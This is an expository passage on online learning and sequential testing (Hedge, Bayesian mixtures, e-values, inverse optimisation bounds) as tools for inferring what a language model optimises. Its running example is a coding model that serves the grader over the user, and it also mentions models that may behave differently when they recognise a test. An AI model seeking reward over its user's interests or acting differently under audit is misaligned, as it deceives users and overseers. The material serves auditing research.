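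Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm reduces a hypothesis's weight after a mistake but keeps the hypothesis. All weights start at 1. The observer predicts whichever action has more total weight behind it, then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis that was wrong by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 gives the halving algorithm.

The proof of its mistake bound is almost as short. Whenever the observer errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. Meanwhile, a hypothesis that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least β^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Since the total started at N,

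observer's mistakes ≤ [ln N + m ln(1/β)] / ln[2/(1 + β)]

With β = 1/2, the right-hand side is about 2.41 × (m + log2 N). If the best of 1,000 hypotheses makes 20 mistakes, the observer makes at most 72 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

Moving β towards 1 lowers the multiplier on m, but never below 2. A fixed voting rule can't do better in the worst case. If two hypotheses always disagree and the outcome is always the opposite of the vote, the observer is wrong every time, while one of the hypotheses is right at least half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth avoid this by having the observer pick a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it. The observer's expected error rate can then come as close as desired to that of the best hypothesis. Sharma and Murthy add the condition that whoever chooses the outcome does so before seeing the prediction.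 A researcher can easily arrange this with a language model by not showing it the prediction.

### Hedge

Hypotheses about a model usually give probabilities, and some errors are worse than others. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) extends weighted majority to any loss between 0 and 1. The paper introduces its algorithm, Hedge, with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets a group of friends bet instead. The gambler divides each race's stake among the friends according to how well they have been doing, and hopes to end up with nearly as much money as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet.

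In Hedge, the observer's loss on a task is the weighted average of the hypotheses' losses. The observer then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where η, the learning rate, controls how quickly the weights change. Freund and Schapire treat the starting weights as a kind of prior, and their guarantee is strongest for the hypotheses that start with the most weight. The guarantee doesn't assume that any hypothesis is right, and it holds even if an opponent who knows the current weights chooses the losses.

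With equal starting weights, regret after T tasks is at most ln N/η + ηT/8. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives the best choice for this bound, η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the two terms equal:

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

This limit matches the known lower bound on worst-case regret. It grows more slowly than the number of tasks, so regret per task shrinks towards zero. With three hypotheses, the limit is 2.3 over ten tasks and 23 over a thousand. The observer has to know the number of tasks, T, in advance to set η. An observer who doesn't know T can guess it and restart with double the guess each time that many tasks have passed, which makes the limit somewhat larger.

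In the coding example, one suitable loss is the probability that a hypothesis assigned to the choice the model did not make. The total loss over the ten tasks is 2.6 for "serves the grader", 5.0 for "indifferent" and 7.4 for "serves the user". Hedge's total loss is 3.99, so its regret is 1.39. The final weights are 89.6%, 9.4% and 1.0% respectively. These weights depend on η, which the observer chose to get a good guarantee rather than to reflect the strength of the evidence, so they are not probabilities that the hypotheses are true.

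### The Bayesian mixture

Hedge's bound does not cover log loss, the measure that Orseau and colleagues used to compare agents with devices, because log loss has no upper limit. A hypothesis that gives an action a probability of zero has an infinite loss if the action happens. But the Bayesian mixture has a better guarantee for log loss than Hedge has for bounded losses. In the mixture, the observer predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the same factor as Hedge with η = 1, because exp(−log loss) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened.

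Multiplying the observer's predictions together gives the probability of the whole sequence of actions:

P(mixture) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_N P_N

Here each w is a prior weight and each P is the probability that one hypothesis gave to the whole sequence. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) includes the short proof of the regret bound. Let P* be the largest of the P's, and let w be that hypothesis's prior weight. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term:

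P(mixture) ≥ w × P*

Taking minus the natural logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−ln P(mixture) ≤ −ln P* + ln(1/w)

The left-hand side is the observer's total log loss, and −ln P* is the best hypothesis's total log loss. The difference between them, the regret, is therefore at most ln(1/w).

This limit stays the same however many tasks there are, whereas Hedge's grows with the number of tasks. If an observer gives three hypotheses equal weight, its total loss can exceed that of the best one by at most ln 3, or 1.10. Orseau and colleagues gave their agent and device mixtures half the weight each, so the combined predictor's loss could exceed that of the better mixture by at most ln 2, or 0.69. The proof requires every hypothesis to assign a probability to every action, but none of them has to be true. The limit is useful only if the best hypothesis had a reasonable prior weight,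 which is harder to arrange in a very large hypothesis space.

For the coding model, the calculation goes as follows.

| Predictor | Probability of the ten choices | Log loss | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the grader | 0.9^8 × 0.1^2 = 0.00430 | 5.45 | 0.815 |
| Indifferent | 0.5^10 = 0.000977 | 6.93 | 0.185 |
| Serves the user | 0.1^8 × 0.9^2 = 0.0000000081 | 18.63 | 0.0000015 |
| Mixture of all three | 0.00176 | 6.34 | – |

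The regret is 6.34 − 5.45 = 0.89, which is under the limit of 1.10. It also equals the logarithm of the factor by which the best hypothesis's weight has grown, ln(0.815 ÷ 0.333). Regret therefore gets close to its limit only when the best hypothesis has nearly all the weight, so high regret within the limit does not indicate a problem.

The weights also depend on the decision rules. If the observer had used 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the same ten choices would have given "serves the grader" a weight of 0.873.

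### Tasks on which user and grader agree

Behaviour that two hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change the odds between them, so tasks on which the user and the grader agree can't help decide between "serves the user" and "serves the grader". If the user and the grader both want a bug fixed, each hypothesis gives fixing it a probability of 0.9. Fixing the bug multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 and leaving it in multiplies them by 0.1/0.1, both of which equal 1. After the ten conflicts, the odds for the grader against the user are 531,441 to 1, and further tasks on which the two agree would not change them.

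Agreed tasks do count against "indifferent", under which the right choice had a probability of only 0.5. Adding five successes on these tasks to the ten conflicts would raise the weight of "serves the grader" from 0.815 to 0.988. A model that served its user would have behaved the same way on all five, so this increase is not strong new evidence of reward-seeking. Researchers who report such a weight should therefore separate the conflicts from the other tasks.

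### When the evidence is strong enough

The weights on the hypotheses change as evidence comes in, and at some point the researcher has to decide whether to report a finding. With a conventional test, repeatedly checking the result and stopping when it looks good is dangerous. Such a test yields a p-value, the probability of evidence at least as strong as that observed if the null hypothesis (the default explanation that the evidence has to overturn) is true. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a researcher who checks the p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

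E-values let a researcher check the results repeatedly. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains that the simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio against a fixed null, which is the probability of the observed result under a rival hypothesis divided by its probability under the null. The researcher multiplies together the ratios from successive tasks.

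Let the null hypothesis be "indifferent" and the rival "serves the grader". Each choice for the grader multiplies the running ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each choice for the user multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the model is indifferent, the two choices are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) explains this kind of test in terms of betting. The researcher starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the researcher cannot expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the null is false. Ville's inequality makes this precise by showing that, if the null is true, the probability that the running ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

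To see why, imagine that the researcher stops betting once the amount in hand reaches 1/α. The game was fair, so the average amount in hand is still at most one dollar. If the researcher reached 1/α with a probability greater than α, those cases alone would push the average above one dollar. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents the result as an extension of Markov's inequality, which rests on the same argument, from a single moment to all moments at once. A researcher who rejects the null only when the ratio reaches 1/α can therefore check the ratio after every task and stop at any point, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below α.

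At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ratio has to reach 20 for the researcher to reject the null hypothesis. The model sided with the grader on eight of the ten coding tasks. The ratio of "serves the grader" to "indifferent" is therefore 0.00430/0.000977, or 4.4, so the researcher can't yet reject indifference. If the model also sided with the grader on the next three tasks, the ratio would rise to 25.7. The ratio of "serves the grader" to "serves the user" is already 531,441, so the researcher can reject "serves the user".

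The order of the choices affects when the test can stop but not the final weights. If the model had sided with the grader on the first six tasks, the ratio would have reached 34 and the researcher could have rejected indifference at that point, regardless of the later choices. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a formula for the average length of such a test if the rival hypothesis is true. The main term is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of the log ratio per task, which is 3.00/0.37 here, or about eight tasks.

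A threshold of 20 is slightly stricter than it needs to be. The ratio usually jumps past 20 without landing on it, so the true false-alarm rate in this example is about 3.5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds that keep the guarantee, and even lower ones for researchers who commit to a maximum number of observations.

The researcher must also choose the rival hypothesis without looking at the outcomes it will predict, because a rival fitted afterwards can never do worse than the null. If the model sides with the grader in eight choices out of ten, changing the rival to "sides with the grader 80% of the time" raises the ratio to 6.9. After a single task, a fitted rival assigns the observed choice a probability of 1 and produces a ratio of 2, whatever the model did. The researcher can legitimately estimate the rate along the way, predicting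 each choice only from the earlier ones. If the first prediction is an even chance and later ones follow the counting rule used in Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture, the ratio for the same ten choices is only 2.1.

Polson and colleagues prove that predictors built this way, from past data alone, give valid tests, which control the false-alarm rate, while predictors designed for the lowest possible regret generally do not. The Bayesian mixture achieves both low regret and a controlled false-alarm rate, so a researcher who is unsure which rival to use can bet with a mixture of several.

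The guarantee also covers only the null hypothesis the researcher wrote down. A model that cares about neither party might still side with the grader 60% of the time because the grader's choice usually takes less code. The average multiplier for that model is 1.16, so the 5% limit no longer applies. The researcher can cover every rate up to 60% by testing against 0.6 instead of 0.5, but the ratio after the ten tasks then falls from 4.4 to 1.6. Rejecting indifference doesn't show whether the model serves the user or the grader, because six successes in a row on tasks where the two agree would also take the original ratio to 34.

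### Adaptive audits of AI systems

Recent work applies sequential tests to AI systems, mostly to detect failures. *E-valuator* (2025), for example, tests whether an AI agent's final output will be correct, using the scores that a checking program gives to each successive step. The test limits how often a successful run is wrongly flagged.

Zhou and colleagues' work is closer to how researchers investigate a model. Developers often check a system on 10 to 50 cases, choosing each case based on earlier results. Because they look for failures, the results can't be used to estimate average performance. Zhou and colleagues asked what such a search can establish, and used two opposing null hypotheses to answer the question.

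The "model's null" is that the system averages at least a target score q in every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of its inputs. Rejecting it means that at least one of these subgroups averages below q. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search settles on failing subgroups within m cases. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

In each round, the auditor picks a suspect subgroup, draws a case from it and has the system's answer marked. The simplest test of the model's null uses the likelihood ratio of an accuracy somewhat below the target to the target accuracy. If these are 75% and 85%, for instance, a wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. Once the auditor has used up the budget, a second ratio starts to accumulate evidence that the suspect subgroups are good enough.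 The audit stops when either ratio reaches 1/α. The two nulls can't both be true, so running both tests doesn't require a stricter threshold.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test of the auditor's null has at most an α chance of passing a sound system before the m-th case, because the auditor might still be about to find a failure. They also prove that, as the budget grows, passing the audit comes to mean that the system has no failing subgroup, but only if the auditor is strong enough to eventually find one if it exists.

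One version of the test uses expert weighting, with accuracy levels rather than objectives as the experts. The program keeps a grid of possible values for the lower accuracy instead of fixing it at 75%, weights each value by how well it has predicted the marks so far, and bets with the weighted average. The update raises each likelihood ratio to a power that acts as a learning rate, as in Hedge. Another refinement spreads the stake over many possible starting points, in case the auditor needs time to find the weak spot.

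The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Zhou and colleagues simulated whether the system answered correctly, making it worse at chemistry by varying amounts, and ran each setting 100 times with up to 250 marked answers. The test with both refinements detected the failures most often. An auditor who already knew the weakness could reject the null hypothesis for the model after 15 to 25 answers. No method reported a failure when there was none. Auditors who fixed their sampling plans in advance often passed flawed systems. Those results were formally correct, because the systems had passed those audits, but they are easy to misread as proof of robustness.

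The second experiment used a real system, in which a language model extracted details of patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. Zhou and colleagues set a target of 83%, and 11 categories fell below it. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the test with both refinements again needed fewer cases than any alternative except one whose auditor was given the weak categories in advance. A third experiment, with simulated errors in classifying birds, showed similar trends.

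All of these experiments tested accuracy. In principle, researchers could use the same design to search for kinds of task on which a model sides with the grader against the user more often than a set rate. A rejection would show that such tasks exist, but either a crude habit or a deliberate pursuit of reward could produce the model's behaviour on them.

When a researcher tests many kinds of task, one may cross the threshold by luck. If the researcher keeps a separate ratio for each of ten kinds, the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, raises the threshold tenfold, from 20 to 200. Bharti and colleagues examined two ways of combining the ratios that keep the threshold at 20. Multiplying them works well when there is a little evidence everywhere. Ten independent ratios of 4.4 have a product of nearly three million, though none would be convincing alone. Averaging works better when the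 evidence is concentrated. If one ratio is 300 and the other nine are 0.5, the average is 30, but the product is below 1. Bharti and colleagues constructed a test that balances the two. It matches the Bonferroni correction's rate when only a few kinds of task show a problem and stops much sooner when many do.

These combined tests show whether anything is wrong, but not which suspected patterns are real. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that use generative models to look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as often writing more than 100 words when asked to summarise a famous novel. These patterns describe behaviour without establishing what it is for. Without statistical safeguards, the false discovery rate, meaning the expected share of reported patterns that are false, ranged from 40% to 95%.

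Madras and colleagues then had the programs use half of their queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them on fresh outputs. A filter converts each result into an e-value and accepts the k strongest patterns only if each has an e-value of at least K/(kα), where K is the maximum number of patterns under test and α is the limit on the false discovery rate. With K = 10 and α = 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 100, while five together need 20 each. The filter reduced the false discovery rate to about the target, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

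Part of that drawback comes from fixing K in advance, since setting it too high makes the filter needlessly strict. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, instead uses the number of patterns the program actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it gives the program only a coarse grade of the evidence for choosing what to test next, and stops testing any pattern that has reached a preset e-value or number of rounds. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

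## How the size of the hypothesis space enters the bounds

Researchers who don't know what a model optimises will want to consider many hypotheses. A longer list is more likely to include a good one, but it leaves less prior weight for each. This loosens the regret bounds very little, because they depend on the number of hypotheses, N, only through its logarithm.

Over 10,000 tasks, Hedge's limit of √((T/2) ln N) is about 186 for 1,000 hypotheses and 263 for a million. Extending the list from a thousand to a million therefore improves the guarantee on total loss if the best new hypothesis has a total loss more than 77 below that of the best original one, or 0.0077 per task.

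With equal weights on N hypotheses, the Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds the best hypothesis's by at most ln N, which is 6.9 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) for 1,000 hypotheses and 13.8 for a million. Suppose the best of the original 1,000 gives each of the model's choices a probability of 0.8, and a hypothesis added in expanding the list to a million gives each a probability of 0.9. The added hypothesis has 0.118 nats less log loss per choice, so it makes up for the 6.9-nat increase in the limit after 59 choices.

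### Hypotheses that predict the same behaviour

In the balloon gridworld, a mixture of the four goals has a regret of at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats. The devices' 24 contexts allow 4^24 deterministic rules, and an equal-weight mixture of those rules has a regret of at most 24 × ln 4, or 33.3 nats. That equals the total loss from 24 random guesses among four moves, at 1.4 nats per guess.

The observer's actual loss is often lower than the bound. When a system enters a context for the first time, a quarter of the remaining rules predict each move. After that, all the surviving rules agree about that context. If the system follows one of the rules and enters only four contexts, the observer's total loss is therefore 5.5 nats. Rules that differ only in the other 20 contexts make the same predictions in those four, so they act as one hypothesis with their combined weight.

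In any mixture, if several hypotheses predict the behaviour equally well, the regret is at most ln(1/w), where w is their combined prior weight. A researcher can split reward-seeking into ten variants that predict the same actions without making the mixture's predictions worse, provided the variants share the original weight. If the researcher instead gave every hypothesis on the list equal weight, reward-seeking would become ten times as probable as "serves the user" only because someone had described it in more detail.

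### Infinite lists

A researcher can't give every hypothesis on an infinite list the same weight, but can give simpler hypotheses more weight. One way is to write each hypothesis as a string of binary digits, using a code in which no hypothesis's string is the beginning of another's. A hypothesis that takes k bits gets a weight of 2^−k. The code ensures that the weights add up to at most 1, and the regret against a k-bit hypothesis is at most k ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

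An arbitrary gridworld rule needs two bits for each of the 24 contexts, or 48 bits, which is again 33.3 nats. In a suitable language, "turn left at walls and otherwise go straight" might take only 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. The infinitely many longer rules on the list don't raise the 6.9-nat limit.

The choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant. Adding a translator to a description in one language makes it a description in the other, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the translator.

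Description lengths can't cover a continuous range of hypotheses. Suppose a model sides with the grader whenever the reward at stake is above some threshold, which could be any number between 0 and 1. There are more such numbers than finite descriptions. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) notes that no prior can give a positive weight to every member of such a large class.

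For yes-or-no predictions, the Littlestone dimension measures the size of a hypothesis class, even an infinite one. It is defined using trees of situations, where the model's answer at each step determines which situation comes next. The dimension, D, is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom matches some hypothesis in the class. If one hypothesis in the class is always right, the best deterministic predictor makes exactly D mistakes in the worst case. A tree of depth D has 2^D paths, and each path needs its own hypothesis, so a finite class of N hypotheses has dimension at most log2 N, which is also the halving algorithm's limit on mistakes. If no hypothesis is always right, the best achievable regret over T predictions is of order √(DT).

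An infinite class can have a very small dimension. One example is a class with infinitely many tasks and one hypothesis for each, which is that the model will sabotage that task and no other. An observer who predicts good behaviour until the first sabotage makes at most one mistake, because the sabotaged task identifies the right hypothesis, so the dimension is 1. But the threshold hypotheses have an infinite dimension, because an opponent can keep choosing tasks inside the range of thresholds still possible and make the observer wrong every time.

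But those mistakes become trivial. Suppose the grader's approval is worth an unknown amount θ between 0 and 1 to the model, and siding with the user on a given task is worth x. The observer predicts the model's choice using the midpoint of the values of θ that are still possible. A mistake happens only if x lies between the midpoint and θ, so each mistake at least halves the range. By the model's own valuation, the predicted option is worse than the chosen one by at most 1/2 at the first mistake, 1/4 at the second, and 1/8 at the third. These losses add up to at most 1, even if the mistakes never stop. With continuous objectives, it therefore makes sense to ignore errors below a certain size or to add up the losses.

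### Learning a reward from repeated tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) takes the first approach. A machine acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person's reward has a fixed part, which the machine doesn't know, and a task-specific part, which it knows. For a self-driving car, the task-specific part might reward parking in a space, while the fixed part might penalise boxing in the neighbouring cars. The machine makes a mistake when its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, and the person then demonstrates the best policy.

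Many reward functions explain any single demonstration. Amin and colleagues call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment and with every task reward. They prove that two functions are equivalent only if they differ by the same constant in every state. Doubling a reward function doesn't usually give an equivalent one, because it changes how the person weighs that function against the known task reward. The machine only needs to find the right equivalence class, so they set the reward of one reference state to zero and measure the others against it.

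If the machine can choose the tasks, it can find the rewards by binary search. In every state except the reference state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state. Suppose the unknown reward of one state is 0.3 and the search starts with the range −1 to 1. With a task reward of 0, the person stays, so the unknown reward is at least 0. The person then leaves at −0.5, stays at −0.25, and leaves at −0.375. These four demonstrations narrow the range to between 0.25 and 0.375.

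Each demonstration shows what the person would do in every state, so the machine can search for all the rewards at once. It needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to find every reward to within ε, regardless of the number of states. Ten are enough for an accuracy of 0.001.

A machine that does not choose its own tasks may never learn the rewards. If the same task came up every day, it could keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more. It can still limit its mistakes, however. Amin and colleagues represent the reward by d weights and keep an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains every weighting still under consideration. The machine acts on the weighting at the centre. After a mistake, the demonstration shows which side of a cut through the centre contains the true weighting. The machine discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around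 what remains.

Each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). No cut ever removes a weighting whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume can't shrink forever. This gives

mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

which is of order d² log(d/ε). With ten weights and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter raises it to about 2,580, while having a hundred weights at the original tolerance raises it to about 168,000. The number of possible policies, which can be astronomically large, doesn't appear in the formula.

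Amin and colleagues also prove that any method can be forced to make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their proof, an opponent tests one weight at a time, setting the task reward so that the unknown weight is equally likely to tip the choice either way. One pass through all d weights causes about d/2 mistakes and halves the uncertainty about each weight. The opponent can repeat this about log(1/ε) times. Binary search avoids the factor of d because one demonstration resolves a question about every weight.

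These results assume that the person demonstrates a whole policy. If the person shows only single runs, the machine has to average a batch of them before each cut, and the limit on mistakes grows roughly in proportion to d²/ε². The single-run case is closer to that of a language model, where a researcher sees samples of behaviour and never a complete policy.

Amin and colleagues infer a human's reward so that a machine can serve that person. When the observed party is a trained model, researchers can run it on every task rather than wait for it to correct a bad prediction, and they can often choose the tasks. But binary search requires the observed party to add the task reward to its own reward without rescaling it. A researcher can write in a prompt that an action earns 0.3 points without knowing whether, or how much, the model values points.

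The ellipsoid algorithm also assumes that every demonstration is optimal. A single mistake by the model could lead the researcher to rule out the true reward, and later observations wouldn't restore it. The person in the paper wants the machine to learn, but a model that recognises a test may not help the researcher in the same way.

### From growing regret to finite regret

Research on online inverse linear optimisation takes the other approach and adds up the cost of every error. In each round, the observer sees a set of options and predicts which one the observed party will choose. Each option has d numerical attributes. For a computer program, these might include its length, its running time and the number of tests it passes. The observed party multiplies each attribute by a hidden weight, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The observer then sees that choice,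 and

regret = total value of the chosen options − total value of the predicted options

where both values use the hidden weights. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, compare the observer to a medical resident who sees which treatments a senior doctor chooses but never hears why. The resident doesn't find out how much worse a mistaken recommendation was, so the observer can't calculate its own regret.

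Unlike Hedge's regret, this regret compares the observer with the true objective, which the theory assumes is linear. It also weights errors by the observed party's values, which may not be the ones a developer cares about. If a coding model is almost indifferent between fixing a bug and hiding it, wrongly predicting that choice adds almost nothing to the regret, even though the developer may care a great deal about which one the model does.

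*An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives the full version of a 2017 result in which regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. The average error per round therefore shrinks towards zero, although the total keeps growing. One of the paper's methods is a multiplicative weights algorithm related to Hedge, with weights on attributes instead of hypotheses. These weights are the estimated objective, so a short list of attributes covers infinitely many objectives.

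Regret can grow much more slowly because each observed choice rules out many objectives. A simple way to use this is to cover the space of objectives with a grid, so that every objective is within ε of a grid point. With d weights, this takes about (A/ε)^d points for some constant A, and the logarithm of this number is proportional to d. The grid adds an error of up to 2ε per round. Setting ε to 1/T keeps the total error to at most 2, and the remaining regret is of order d log T. T remains in the bound because longer runs need finer grids.

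Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel reached a bound of d⁴ log T with a different method, and Gollapudi and colleagues reached d log T. Both groups tracked the region where the true objective could be, and describing that region took more computation with every observation. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, achieved d log T with a method whose computation per round doesn't grow with T. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) keeps the same bound and removes a computationally heavy step from each update.

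Any regret bound must depend on d to some extent. Suppose that each of the first d rounds offers two options that differ in only one attribute, a different one each time, and that a coin toss decided whether that attribute's hidden weight is positive or negative. Earlier choices give no information about the next one, so any observer is wrong half the time on average. If each mistake adds a fixed amount of regret, the expected regret is proportional to d. Sakaue and colleagues prove a lower bound of Bd/4, where B is the most that a difference between two objectives can matter in one round.

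Other papers give a lower bound of order √d because they use a different scale. They require the squares of the hidden weights to add up to at most 1, and the squares of each option's attributes to do the same. If all d weights are equally large, each is then 1/√d. Each mistake adds 2/√d to the regret, and mistakes happen in half of the d rounds on average, so the expected regret is √d. Cai and colleagues show that Dewasurendra's lower bound of order d also becomes √d on this scale.

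Until 2026, it was not known whether regret could stay below a reasonable bound forever. Gollapudi and colleagues had found a bound that did not depend on T, but it grew exponentially with d. Others found smaller bounds by restricting the options.

- Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, assume a gap Δ between the best option and the others, and obtain a regret of order 1/Δ².
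- Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, obtain d log d for "M-convex" sets of options. An example is choosing five items out of twenty. If the observed party could have swapped one chosen item for another and didn't, the chosen item has at least as high a weight.
- Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, considers options described by whole numbers, with a single best option each time. The number of wrong predictions is then finite as well as the regret.

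Kitaoka's result is useful for the indifferent coding model because it limits the total number of wrong predictions, however little they matter to the model's objective. An observer with finite regret could still make trivial errors forever.

Dewasurendra's August 2026 paper gave the first finite limit for arbitrary options that doesn't grow exponentially with d. It builds on work with finite classes of reward functions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) assumes that the unknown reward belongs to a known class and that the learner receives a good answer to each question, but no indication of whether its own answer was also good. According to Dewasurendra, the learner's total shortfall for a finite class is of the order of the logarithm of the number of reward functions.

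To handle a continuous class, Dewasurendra uses grids of every fineness at once. A grid point supports an option if the option scores close to the best under it, and the observer predicts the option whose supporting grid points have the most total weight. After seeing the actual choice, the observer deletes the grid points that don't support it and doubles the weight of those that support it but not the prediction. The prediction had at least as much supporting weight as the actual choice, so the observer deletes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never rises above its starting value of 1.

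On each grid, a point close to the true objective is never eliminated, and its weight doubles whenever the prediction's shortfall exceeds that grid's tolerance. If the j-th grid has N_j points, the weight starts at 2^−j/N_j and can't exceed 1, so it can double at most log2 N_j + j times. Each successive grid covers errors half as large, while the maximum number of these errors rises by only about d. As with the single threshold, the grids' contributions to the total error shrink fast enough for the total to be finite, and it is of order d.

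The winning option might not be the best one under any single objective. Papers in this field call a method that allows this improper. A proper method chooses an estimated objective before seeing the options, then predicts the best option under that estimate. An improper method has a drawback for anyone who wants to know what a model is optimising, because its predictions may be excellent without coming from any candidate objective.

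In September, Cai and colleagues achieved a bound of order d with a proper and efficient method. An AI system called Cogentic, which uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result without human help after the initial prompt. The observer keeps one estimate of the hidden weights and a matrix recording how much it has learned in each direction. After a mistake, it shifts the estimate towards the difference between the chosen option and the predicted one, with larger steps in unexplored directions. Earlier proofs measured accumulated learning with a quantity that can grow as log T. Cai and colleagues use one that starts at d, decreases with every step and can't fall below zero, which limits the sum of the squared step sizes over any number of rounds.

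The same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) achieved a regret bound of order √d, the lowest possible, with an improper method that is extremely slow. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same order with a proper method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of d and T. This method modifies Cai and colleagues' matrix so that the observer removes an old record once its estimate has moved far from where it was when the record was made. When records were permanent, the observer had to make each one small, which added a factor of √d to the bound.

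The constants matter in practice. With d = 100 attributes, Gupta and colleagues bound regret at about 128 and Cai and colleagues at about 2,080. Sakaue's bound is 2^21 × √d, or about 21 million. Since a single mistake adds at most 2 to the regret, this bound guarantees nothing useful in the first ten million rounds.

### Choices that are not optimal

All of these results assume that the observed party chooses optimally. Cai and colleagues relax this assumption, requiring only that each choice is at least as good as the observer's prediction by the observed party's own standard. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, drops this condition too. The regret, now measured against the actual choices, is of order √d + d^(1/4) × √D, where D is the total value that the observed party has lost through poor choices. The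 observer doesn't need to know D in advance. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, log d replaces √d in this bound, so including irrelevant attributes increases the bound much less.

A model that follows the Boltzmann rule keeps making small errors, so on similar tasks D grows in proportion to T. The limit then grows as √T, as in the original work by Bärmann and colleagues. The finite limits are therefore of little direct use for a language model whose choices remain partly random. A researcher could instead study the option the model chooses most often on each task, but that discards how often it chooses the others.

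The table gives each bound up to a constant factor. "One optimisation" means finding the best available option under one candidate objective.

| Work | Regret after T rounds | Assumptions about the options and choices | Computing cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 and 2020 | √T | Any options, optimal choices | One optimisation and about d operations |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ log T | Any options, optimal choices | Polynomial in d and T |
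| Gollapudi and colleagues, first method | d log T | Any options, optimal choices | Polynomial, estimated at d⁵T³ or more |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, second method | exp(d log d) | Any options, optimal choices | Polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | d log T | Any options, optimal choices | One optimisation, about d² operations and a projection |
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | 1/Δ² | A gap Δ between the best option and the rest | One optimisation and a convex minimisation |
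| Oki and Sakaue, 2026 | d log d | M-convex options, optimal choices | A centre of gravity in d dimensions |
| Kitaoka, September 2026 | d², times a factor for the attributes' range | Whole-number options, one best option | One optimisation, plus about d² operations and a projection after a mistake |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | d | Any options, optimal choices | T to a power proportional to d |
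| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | d | Any options, choices at least as good as the predictions | One optimisation and about d² operations |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | √d | Any options, optimal choices | dT to a power proportional to d |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √d | Any options, choices at least as good as the predictions | One optimisation and polynomial arithmetic |
| Sakaue, November 2026 | √d + d^(1/4) × √D | Any options, poor choices allowed | One optimisation and about log T estimates to update |

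### When d is very large

How useful the bounds are depends on the attributes the researcher chooses. A small d does not help if the objective depends on something those attributes leave out.

Neural networks could represent far richer objectives, and Dewasurendra proves a finite limit for them too. But the limit is at least three times the number of weights, multiplied by the largest possible error in one round. For a network with a billion weights, the limit would be no better than assuming every prediction is as wrong as possible until the observer had seen at least three billion choices.

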